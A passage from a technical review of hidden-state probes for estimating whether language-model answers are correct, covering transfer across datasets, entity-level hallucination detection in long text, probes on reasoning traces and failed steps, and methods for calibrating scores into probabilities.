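| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

The four-case labels did better in five of the six tests on new datasets, all except Qwen on PopQA. On TriviaQA, ordinary labels did better for two of the three models. One would expect this reversal if ordinary labels let a probe learn cues that only work on TriviaQA. The gaps for Qwen on PopQA (0.012) and Llama on HaluEval (0.016) are small enough to be chance, so the four-case labels were clearly better in four tests.

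Besides using different labels, the four-case probes read the hidden state at the added word, while the ordinary probes read it at the end of the answer. By the time the model has processed "True", it may have compared that word with the answer, which would make information about correctness easier to extract. The two kinds of probe also had test sets of different sizes, so they did not always score the same answers. A fairer comparison would add "True" to every answer and train a probe at that word with ordinary labels. Bhandari and colleagues recommend training ordinary probes there as a next step.

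Where the networks are applied matters. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the four-case networks at the end of TriviaQA answers, with no added word, Gemma's network still scored 0.703, but Llama's and Qwen's did not do significantly better than chance.

### Why transfer fails

Bhandari and colleagues consider three explanations for failed transfer: the probe learns dataset-specific cues, the probe is too simple, or the model has no signal of correctness that is shared across datasets.

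The evidence for dataset cues is strong. A rule based on the task alone nearly matched the best detectors on RAGTruth, and the reversal in Bhandari and colleagues' results fits the same explanation. However, their labels do not remove every cue. Suppose long answers are wrong 70 percent of the time and short answers are right 70 percent of the time. A network can predict 1 for a long answer followed by "False" or a short one followed by "True", and 0 otherwise. It will be right 70 percent of the time without any information about the facts.

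The evidence for more complex probes is weaker. Neural networks beat all the linear probes in five of the six transfer tests, but the four-case labels put linear probes at a disadvantage (see the section on probes). For Qwen on PopQA, a simple mean-difference direction scored 0.672 and the network 0.573, although the same direction had scored only 0.541 on TriviaQA validation questions.

Another experiment suggests that compressing the hidden state can be risky. On Gemma, Bhandari and colleagues kept only the directions with the largest values in the TriviaQA training data and trained new networks on them. The table shows how much of the full network's AUROC above 0.5 the new networks retained.

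| Directions kept (of 2,304) | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 32 | 82% | 86% | 26% |

A developer who looked only at TriviaQA results might accept 64 directions and lose almost half of the signal on PopQA. This result comes from one model with one training run per size, but it shows why validation on the training dataset is a poor way to judge how far a probe can be simplified.

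The claim that models have no shared signal is too strong, at least for short factual questions. Linear discriminant analysis with the four-case labels scored 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. As noted earlier, a linear probe's success with these labels means that the models themselves compare the added word with some property of the answer. That property could be something other than truth, such as how familiar a name is, which would also help on all three datasets.

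It is still unclear whether recalling a fact and solving an equation share a correctness signal. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that different skills have mostly separate signals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probes failed on mathematics after training on trivia, which also suggests separate signals.

Training on many datasets is a practical response to all three explanations, because cues that work on one dataset often fail on another. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that such training improves transfer, as did *The confidence manifold* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), which Bhandari and colleagues cite. Kapoor and colleagues' adapters, trained on 16 datasets, also transferred better than Orgad and colleagues' probes, each trained on one. But adapters differ from probes in other ways, so that comparison can't show how much the variety of datasets contributed.

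### A test that holds out whole datasets

A random split of a mixed dataset mostly tests a probe or adapter on questions like those it was trained on. The procedure below tests it on new kinds of questions. The procedure assumes eight graded datasets but works with fewer.

1. Group the datasets by the skill they require. TriviaQA and PopQA both test recall, so holding out one while training on the other tests new questions, not a new kind of task. To test a new task, hold out the whole group.

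2. Hold out one dataset as the test set and train on the other seven. Repeat until each of the eight has been the test set.

3. Choose the layer, token position and penalty using only the seven training datasets. Hold out each of those in turn, and keep the settings with the best average score on them. Choosing the best of 32 equally good layers on the test set itself would inflate the AUROC by about two standard errors if their errors were independent, and by less in practice because neighbouring layers give similar results. With eight datasets, choosing properly takes 28 comparisons of all the layers, one for each pair of datasets left out. At the 30 seconds that Lee and colleagues needed for 5,000 examples, that is about 14 minutes.

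4. Run baselines on the same held-out answers. They should include the best label-free score, with its settings chosen on the training datasets too, and a classifier that uses only task type, answer format and length.

5. Report AUROC for each dataset separately, without reversing scores below 0.5. Report ECE before any recalibration, along with the target model's accuracy on each dataset.

6. Train another probe on part of the held-out dataset and test it on the rest. If this probe does well and the transferred one does badly, the signal is there and more varied training data may help. If both do badly, a different layer, token or adapter is a better bet. If the transferred probe ranks answers well but has a high ECE, it only needs recalibration.

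7. Add unanswerable questions, questions with typos and negated questions as separate test sets, and grade the model's new answers to them. A reworded question can change the answer, so the old grade may no longer apply.

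## Long answers and step-by-step reasoning

One probability per response suits a short answer that is either right or wrong, but a biography or a legal summary may contain dozens of facts. If a response makes 20 claims and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36 percent. Almost two thirds of such responses would get the label "wrong", and the label would not show which claims were wrong.

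Reasoning models write a long trace of working before the final answer, and they often reach a conclusion, check it and try another route. In one test described below, an 8-billion-parameter model gave about seven intermediate answers to each mathematics problem. A single label for the whole trace doesn't show which of those answers were right, and a probe that reads only the end of the trace can't help decide when the model should stop.

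### Labelling entities in long text

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, labelled entities such as names, dates and citations. They preferred them to whole claims because an entity occupies a definite run of tokens. Methods that check claims usually rewrite the text as separate statements first, so the labels no longer correspond directly to the tokens the model wrote.

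Obeso and colleagues took their prompts from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and from a set ten times as large that they built themselves. Their own set covers specialist topics, famous people, research with references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each response, searched the web and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". They counted both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as invented, so a true but obscure fact can count as an error.

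In a check of 50 entities, a human annotator agreed with 84 percent of Claude's labels. The team also planted 904 errors in 100 passages adapted from Wikipedia. Claude caught 81 percent of them but also flagged 16 percent of the unaltered entities. If those rates held for a response in which a fifth of the entities are invented, about 44 percent of its "invented" labels would be false. Claude labelled both the training and the test responses, so a consistent bias, such as a tendency to label obscure names as invented, could inflate a probe's score.

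Some errors lie in how entities are combined rather than in any single entity. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real academy and a real year, but it may be false of the person described. In such cases Claude often labelled the whole phrase.

### Scoring each token as the model writes it

The linear probe is a logistic regression that scores every token instead of just one. It uses the hidden state of each token i, at a layer 95 percent of the way through the model, to compute pᵢ, the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. A high score therefore means a likely error, and a program can flag a name as soon as it appears. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

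Training needs some care, because a label covers the whole entity while the mistake may lie in one token. If "born in 2002" should be "born in 2001", only the last digits are wrong. The loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ CE(y_s, max pᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy, and y is 1 for an invented entity and 0 for a supported one. The first sum runs over all tokens, with y set to 0 for those outside any entity. Because these greatly outnumber the tokens inside entities, tokens inside an entity get a weight wᵢ of 10 and the others get a weight of 1. The second sum runs over entities and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

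Suppose an invented entity has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their cross-entropies add up to 4.02 before weighting, mostly because of the first two tokens, but the entity's loss in the second sum is only 0.11. If the entity is real, its loss in the second sum is 2.30, so the probe must keep every token's score low. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the weight shifts from the first sum, which trains the probe on every token, to the second, which lets it concentrate on the tokens that carry the error.

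### Limiting changes to the text

The LoRA version adds adapters to every layer before the probe. These have to stay on while the model writes, so they may change the response. Obeso and colleagues limited this with a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ) · probe loss + λ · penalty

They tried two penalties, the ordinary next-token training loss and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's response over the original's, so 50 percent means no change in quality.

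| Probe | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no adapter | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The KL penalty preserved the quality of the text and lowered AUROC by only 0.004, so it is the better choice. Most of the paper's other LoRA results come from the next-token penalty at 0.01, which noticeably damaged the model's responses. In a few examples, though, lightly penalised adapters had the welcome effect of making the models more likely to say that they could not confirm a name.

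### How well the probes find invented entities

Obeso and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 25,000 labelled responses from five models. The training data did not include HealthBench (a set of medical prompts) or MATH (a mathematics benchmark). The table gives AUROC.

| Test and model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
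| LongFact, 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Training on labels clearly helped on long text. Token entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, is high wherever a sentence could continue in several ways, whether or not the model can state the facts correctly. Semantic entropy has a similar weakness here. To compute it, the team cut the response just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. Several real colleagues could follow "she worked with", so the continuations can differ in meaning even when all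 of them are true.

The advantage was smaller on short answers. For the 8B model, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on MATH. The TriviaQA scores are inflated for every method, because the team kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

The MATH results suggest that the probes detect more than invented names. Mathematics solutions have no labelled entities, so each solution was given the highest score among its tokens. Longer solutions therefore have more chances of a high score, and they also tend to be wrong more often. But token entropy benefits from the same effect and still reached only 0.689 on the 70B model, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

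#### What a 10 percent false alarm rate means

A probe with an AUROC near 0.9 can still miss many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of supported entities, the LoRA probes caught 68 percent of invented entities in the 8B model's LongFact responses and 72 percent in the 70B model's. The linear probes caught 59 and 65 percent.

The LoRA probe's flags are less reliable when the model invents fewer entities. Suppose the 8B model writes 100 entities and 20 are invented. The probe flags about 14 of the invented ones and 8 of the real ones, so 63 percent of its flags are right. If only 5 are invented, it flags 3 or 4 of them and 9 or 10 real ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are right.

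Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to stop the model mid-answer on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the program replaced the answer with an admission of ignorance. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on the attempted questions rose from 28 to 50 percent, but the share attempted fell from 76 to 19 percent. Wrong answers fell from 55 to about 9 percent of all questions, and right answers from 21 to about 10 percent. The team considers this loss too great for practical use.

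#### Fewer labels, and transfer between short and long text

Smaller training sets also worked. With just 2,000 labelled responses each, all from the target model, the results on LongFact were:

| Target model | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.820 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.838 | 0.895 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.848 | 0.889 |

These scores are close to those of the Llama probes, which had about twelve times as many responses. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't show how scores change with the number of responses. A long response also supplies many labelled entities, while a trivia answer supplies one.

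A product that writes long responses needs labels from long responses, even though short answers are much cheaper to label. In tests with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on short answers from TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact's long responses than probes trained on LongFact, at every size of training set. On TriviaQA, the LongFact probes came within 0.05 of the TriviaQA probes.

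Asking the model about its own text did not replace the probe either. Obeso and colleagues asked the model whether selected sentences from its earlier responses contained made-up claims. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. Training an adapter to answer that question helped only slightly, although LoRA + Prompt had worked well on short answers in other studies. The team tried few variations of this training, so a better prompt or training set might help more.

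### Intermediate answers in a reasoning trace

Intermediate answers are natural units for dividing up a reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each trace wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find any answer in each part and grade it against the reference. They merged parts without an answer into a neighbouring part that had one.

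They trained a small neural network on the last-layer hidden state at the end of each part, using no more than 1,000 problems from any dataset. The search over settings often produced a network with no hidden layer, which is a linear probe. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on a set of logic questions. A probe trained on MATH kept its AUROC on GSM8K but fell to 0.63 on logic. On the harder AIME problems, probes trained on other datasets had ECEs of 0.25 to 0.31.

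The program can use the probe's scores to end the reasoning early, accepting the first intermediate answer whose score passes a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6 percent with 19 percent fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2 percent accuracy with 24 percent fewer tokens. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 87.4 percent for the probe. The comparison did not include stopping once several intermediate answers in a row agree, which would be a stronger baseline and needs no labels.

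Zhang and colleagues found that a probe on an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B did much worse, and they suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. Results with another design make that explanation less certain.

### A lightweight verifier

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) presents LiLaVe, a probe built mainly for Llama 3.1 8B. LiLaVe scores a complete solution using hidden states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens. A set of decision trees turns each of these 80 states into a probability that the final answer is right, and LiLaVe averages the 80 probabilities. Piotrowski and colleagues trained one version per benchmark on about 5,000 solutions, sampled with different amounts of randomness so that many problems had both right and wrong solutions.

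The table compares its AUROC with the AUROCs of three alternatives. The token probabilities come from the end of the solution, and the large verifier is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on more than 250,000 solutions by a DeepSeek mathematics model.

| Test | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Large verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic, hardest version | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
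| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| MATH | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe matched a large verifier that needs far more compute, though the large verifier was at a disadvantage because it was trained on another model's solutions. The score of 0.88 on MATH also shows that a model not trained for long reasoning can have informative hidden states. Zhang and colleagues' weak result for such a model may be due to their use of a single last-layer state.

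Piotrowski and colleagues then used the scores to improve answers. Their weighted voting adds up the LiLaVe scores of the sampled solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two reach 15 with 0.8 and 0.7, then 15 wins by 1.5 to 0.7. Weighted voting beat ordinary voting on all four benchmarks, clearly on MATH but only slightly on GSM-Symbolic. Picking the single highest-scoring solution did worse than weighted voting. With many samples it did worse than even ordinary voting, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution with a high score.

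Asking the model to correct every solution lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because it made many correct solutions wrong. Correcting only solutions with low scores raised accuracy substantially on two benchmarks and slightly on the others. The best score threshold for correction ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, so it needs to be tuned on held-out problems like those in the intended use.

### Reading a conclusion or forecasting one

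A probe applied at the end of a solution can use signs that the model's answer fits the working or that the model was uncertain about it. Halfway through a first attempt, the probe has to predict whether an answer the model hasn't yet written will be right. This is harder, and the prediction may be based largely on how difficult the question is.

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from each paragraph, whether the next intermediate answer would be right. Its accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way to that answer, 69 percent halfway and 79 percent at the answer itself. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77 percent of the answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The training also weighted the two classes to balance them, which can lower accuracy without making the probe worse at ranking right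 answers above wrong ones. AUROC, which measures that ranking, also rose towards the answer, so later hidden states were more informative.

Some of this apparent forecasting may come from assessing an answer that is already in the text. In a trace with seven intermediate answers, the model spends much of the length rechecking a result it has already stated. If it writes "so x = 42" and then "wait, let me check", a probe on the next paragraph can assess whether 42 is right, and the next answer will often be 42 too.

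LiLaVe's results show the same trend without repeated answers. States at the end of a solution gave the best predictions, but states at the first tokens still beat guessing, most clearly on MATH. At that point the model has written almost nothing, so the probe must rely mainly on the question.

A fair test of forecasting uses only text in which the model has not yet stated an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* checks this with a detector that counts an answer as committed where the model first gives it in a recognised format. The test should also compare the forecast with that of an estimator given only the question. A program needs forecasting if it abandons hopeless attempts early, but it can rely on reading the stated answer if it only accepts or rejects finished ones.

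### Finding the step where reasoning fails

When a trace ends in a wrong answer, knowing where the reasoning went wrong would let the model restart from just before that point. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested whether probes can find that point, using the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems.

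They defined the failed step by resampling. From selected points in each wrong trace, the model wrote 4 to 16 new continuations, and the share that reached the right answer estimates the value V of that point. A low value can be temporary, since a later step may recover, so the definition uses the best value still to come in the trace:

best(t) = the highest of V(t), V(t + 1), …, V(T)

The failed step is the first at which best(t) is 0.1 or less. For example, if the values from step 0 onward are 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0, then best(t) is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the trace fails at step 4. It doesn't fail at step 2, even though the value there is 0, because the value rises to 0.25 at step 3.

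About 39 percent of the 4B model's wrong traces had a failed step partway through. In another 56 percent, the model had almost no chance of a right answer from the start, and in the remaining 5 percent, it could still have reached one right up to the end.

Failed steps tend to come late in a trace, so the baseline predicts the failed step from the trace's length alone. It picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through, and the team fitted that fraction on other problems. With a fraction of 0.75, for example, it would pick step 15 in a trace that ends at step 20. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failed step.

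The main comparison used two probes on the 4B model. One was trained on the values found by resampling, the other on whether the final answer was right. Each probe was run with two sets of inputs and five random seeds per set, and all 20 runs scored below the length rule.

| Method | Hits, hidden states only | Hits, with next-token statistics added |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on resampled values | 36% | 34% |
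| Probe trained on final answers | 30% | 34% |
| Length rule | 48% | 48% |

A third probe, trained on the failed steps and given the whole trace, scored 46.3 percent against the rule's 46.9 and did not beat it in any of 10 runs. Averaging five such probes gave a gain of 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. With a different weighting of the training loss, the gain was 1.7 points and could have been chance. The hidden states therefore seem to contain a little information about the failed step beyond the length of the trace.

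Two faults in the data may have kept the probes from finding more. The program read many hidden states up to 512 tokens too early, so in about half of the traces the state meant for the last step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy because each was estimated from only a handful of continuations. Subhnil and colleagues think the label noise matters more. Better data could change the result, but for now no probe in the study is a dependable way to choose where to restart.

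Live monitoring is also difficult because whether step 10 is the failed step depends on whether the model recovers later, and at step 10 it hasn't written the later steps. Resampling avoids this problem but takes a lot of compute. A search based on resampling came within two steps of the failed step in 80 percent of failures. It examined fewer than seven points per trace, but each point needs several continuations. The search used the same resampled values that define the failed step, so its score is not comparable with the probes'.

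The study also found limits to the good results for complete traces. A probe for final correctness reached an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.77 to 0.78. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Piotrowski and colleagues report such a baseline. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe predicted a correct answer for 81 percent of the 8B model's traces with a failed step. It was well calibrated overall, but because about five in six traces were correct, even doubtful ones often scored above 0.5.

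### Which unit to label

The right unit depends on what a program will do with the score.

| Unit | Suitable use | How to get labels | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Warnings or interruptions while the model writes | Copy the label of the entity that contains the token | Most tokens say nothing about truth |
| Entity | Checking names, dates, figures and citations | Judge model with web search | Misses false relations between real things |
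| Claim | Reviewing a finished report | Extract each statement and check it against sources | Slow, and hard to match to tokens |
| Intermediate answer | Ending a reasoning trace early | Compare each stated answer with the reference | Needs problems with a checkable answer |
| Step | Choosing where to restart failed reasoning | Sample continuations from many points | Costly, with no reliable probe yet |
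| Response | Choosing among samples, or withholding an answer | Grade the final answer | Does not locate the error |

Entity scores do not automatically give a good response score. Using the highest entity score makes long responses look worse. Multiplying the probabilities that each entity is right assumes that errors are independent, but a model that confuses two people may get a whole paragraph wrong. A developer who needs both entity and response scores can train on entity labels, then fit a small second classifier on a few hundred graded responses, using the highest score, the average score and the number of entities as inputs.

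## Turning scores into probabilities and decisions

Calibration corrects an estimator's probabilities using graded answers held out from training. A decision rule then turns each probability into an action, such as showing the answer, withholding it or asking a stronger model.

### Four ways to calibrate a score

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both start from a score's log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Temperature scaling divides every z by the same number, T:

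q = sigmoid(z / T)

A program picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out answers. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for every T, so the method can correct scores that are too extreme, but not a probe that scores every answer too high. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the method beat more complicated ones on most of the image classifiers tested.

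Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

q = sigmoid(a · z + b)

The constant b moves all the scores up or down. With a = 1 and b = −1, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.27.

Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a formula. The function never decreases as the score rises, and its steps minimise the squared error. In the five-answer example used earlier to explain AUROC, the answers scored 0.2 and 0.6 are wrong, and those scored 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 are right. The wrong answer at 0.6 scores higher than the right answer at 0.4, so isotonic regression gives both the average of their grades, 0.5. The five scores, from lowest to highest, become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can easily overfit, as shown by its assigning probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 after only five labels.

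Lucena (2018), in *Spline-Based Probability Calibration*, replaced the staircase with a smooth curve f, built from cubic polynomials that join without a kink. The curve minimises

total cross-entropy + (λ/2) · ∫ f″(t)² dt

The second term penalises sharp bends, and cross-validation chooses λ.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing by a positive T preserves that order, as does Platt scaling when a is positive. On one easy set of mathematics problems, where Qwen3 4B answered 94 percent correctly, Ma and colleagues fitted an a of −0.30 to its P(True) scores, which reverses their order. The slope is hard to estimate from so few wrong answers. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair but can create ties. In the five-answer example, it turns the one misordered pair into a tie, which raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 on the answers used for fitting. On new answers, ties can just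 as easily lower AUROC. A spline can reorder scores if it decreases anywhere, although AUROC stayed the same to three decimals in Xiao and colleagues' results.

#### Labels needed, and when calibration does harm

A more flexible curve generally needs more labels. Xiao and colleagues used splines with only two or four knots (the points where the pieces join), and about 700 labels were enough. Ma and colleagues needed as few as 50 labels for isotonic regression, and found that difficult question sets needed fewer than easy ones. When a model is usually right, a small random sample contains few confident mistakes, so it gives little evidence of overconfidence. Ma and colleagues suggest oversampling wrong answers, although the resulting probabilities would need correcting for the higher proportion of wrong answers.

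Calibration can make good probabilities worse. Lucena tested spline calibration, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on predictions of hospital deaths, with about 12,000 held-out cases. Spline calibration lowered the cross-entropy from 0.2525 to 0.2442, but Platt scaling raised it to 0.2535 and isotonic regression raised it to 0.2592.

With Xiao and colleagues' adapters, the benefit depended on the starting point. They trained adapters to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B's answers were right, varying the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). The table gives the adapters' ECE.

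| Batch size | Uncalibrated | Spline | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.044 |

With a batch size of 16, only the spline helped, and only slightly. Another test used a shared judge's estimates for eight models' trivia answers. Temperature scaling and splines lowered ECE by 0.002 to 0.003 on average, while isotonic regression raised it by 0.005 and Platt scaling raised it by 0.013.

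The Platt result is odd because Platt scaling with b = 0 is temperature scaling, and 700 labels are plenty for fitting the two parameters, a and b. This could be because the software used probabilities as inputs instead of their log-odds. In that case, no choice of a and b leaves well-calibrated scores unchanged. Anyone using a ready-made version of Platt scaling should check which input it expects.

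With a few hundred labels, temperature or Platt scaling on log-odds is a sensible default. With more labels, a spline or step function is worth trying if a plot of accuracy against score shows a bend that the simpler methods miss. Each method has to beat the uncalibrated scores on held-out answers.

### Correcting the model's answer probabilities

The four methods above use only the score, so two answers with the same score always get the same correction. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, used hidden states to correct each option of a multiple-choice question separately. For an option with probability p, their probe predicts the residual, the gap between the outcome and the stated probability:

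r = 1 − p if the option is right, and r = −p if it is wrong

The program shifts the predicted residuals so that they add up to zero, then adds them to the probabilities. It replaces any negative results with zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the predicted residuals are −0.30, 0.25, 0 and 0.05. The new probabilities are 0.20, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.10, so the model's answer changes from the first option to the second. Temperature scaling can't change the answer, because it keeps the same option most probable.

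Miao and colleagues trained one probe on 8,400 MMLU questions and another on 10,000 questions about common sense and reading. Across three 7-billion-parameter models, their method, CORAL, raised accuracy by an average of 10 percent and cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 50 percent. On four benchmarks outside the training data, it raised accuracy by 14 percent and cut ECE by 49 percent. Their main probe had four hidden layers, but the design made little difference, and a linear probe slightly outperformed networks with one to three hidden layers.

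The main comparisons leave out temperature scaling fitted on the same questions, which might have achieved much of the reduction in ECE with far less compute. The gain in accuracy is therefore the stronger argument for CORAL. CORAL also needs a list of options and a pass through the model for each one, so it does not apply directly to free-text answers.

### Probes trained with a Brier loss

Training can aim for calibrated probabilities from the start. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) worked with judge models that read two responses, reason about them and choose the better one. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the judge's last token to predict whether that choice was right, using the Brier score as the loss.

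The Brier score and cross-entropy are both lowest on average when the predicted probability is the true one, but cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If a probe gives a wrong answer a 0.99 probability of being right, the loss is 4.6 under cross-entropy and 0.98 under the Brier score. At 0.9999, the losses are 9.2 and 1.0. A few wrongly graded examples can therefore distort a probe less when it is trained with the Brier score. Radharapu and colleagues compared these two losses and a third, and got the best calibration from the Brier score at a middle layer.

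The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the judges. The probes were trained on other examples from PPE, a collection of paired responses. The self-consistency results use ten samples per verdict, which takes about ten times as much computing as the probe.

| Judge and test | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
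| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.145 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes were much better calibrated on the first two tests but hardly better at ranking. On JudgeBench, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.581, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence, and the Qwen probe had 0.712, compared with 0.692. The probes learned from thousands of graded verdicts, which the other two methods did not use. Recalibrating the stated confidence on the same verdicts would make the comparison fairer and could remove much of the gap in ECE.

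On RewardBench, an easier test, the probes gave right verdicts too little confidence. Radharapu and colleagues point out that the judges, which are habitually overconfident, look well calibrated when they are nearly always right. They argue that the probes' caution is desirable in medicine, law and finance, where a confident mistake can do serious harm. But it also makes a system with a fixed confidence threshold withhold more right answers.

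### When the error rate changes

A rise in accuracy is enough to make a well-calibrated estimator too cautious, and a fall makes it overconfident. In the simplest case, called prior probability shift or label shift, the proportions of right and wrong answers change while each class keeps the same distribution of scores. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how Bayes' theorem then gives the correction. If π is the old share of right answers and π′ the new one,

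new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a score of 0.8 was calibrated when 60 percent of answers were right, and now only 30 percent are. The old odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The correction multiplies them by (0.3/0.7)/(0.6/0.4) = 0.286, which gives new odds of 1.14 and a probability of 1.14/2.14, or 0.53. If accuracy had instead risen to 90 percent, the corrected probability would be 0.96.

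*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) expresses this as adding the same constant to every answer's log-odds. Here the constant is −1.25, so the correction is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −1.25.

Developers need to know the new accuracy to apply the correction. If they grade 200 random new answers and find 30 percent right, the 95 percent interval for the accuracy is about 24 to 36 percent. The corrected probability for a score of 0.8 is then between 0.45 and 0.60.

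The scores can also be used to estimate the new accuracy. A program starts with the old accuracy as its estimate, adjusts every score to match it, averages the adjusted scores to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found this old method very competitive, provided the scores are calibrated before the shift.

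A fall in accuracy does not always call for the correction. In the earlier geography and chemistry example, the estimator outputs the model's accuracy on each subject, 0.9 or 0.3. If users start asking more chemistry questions, overall accuracy falls, but both outputs are still right. *Shift Happens* calls this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the chance of success on each input stays the same. The average score already falls as chemistry questions increase, so lowering the scores would count the fall twice. Only graded answers from the new period can show which kind of change has occurred.

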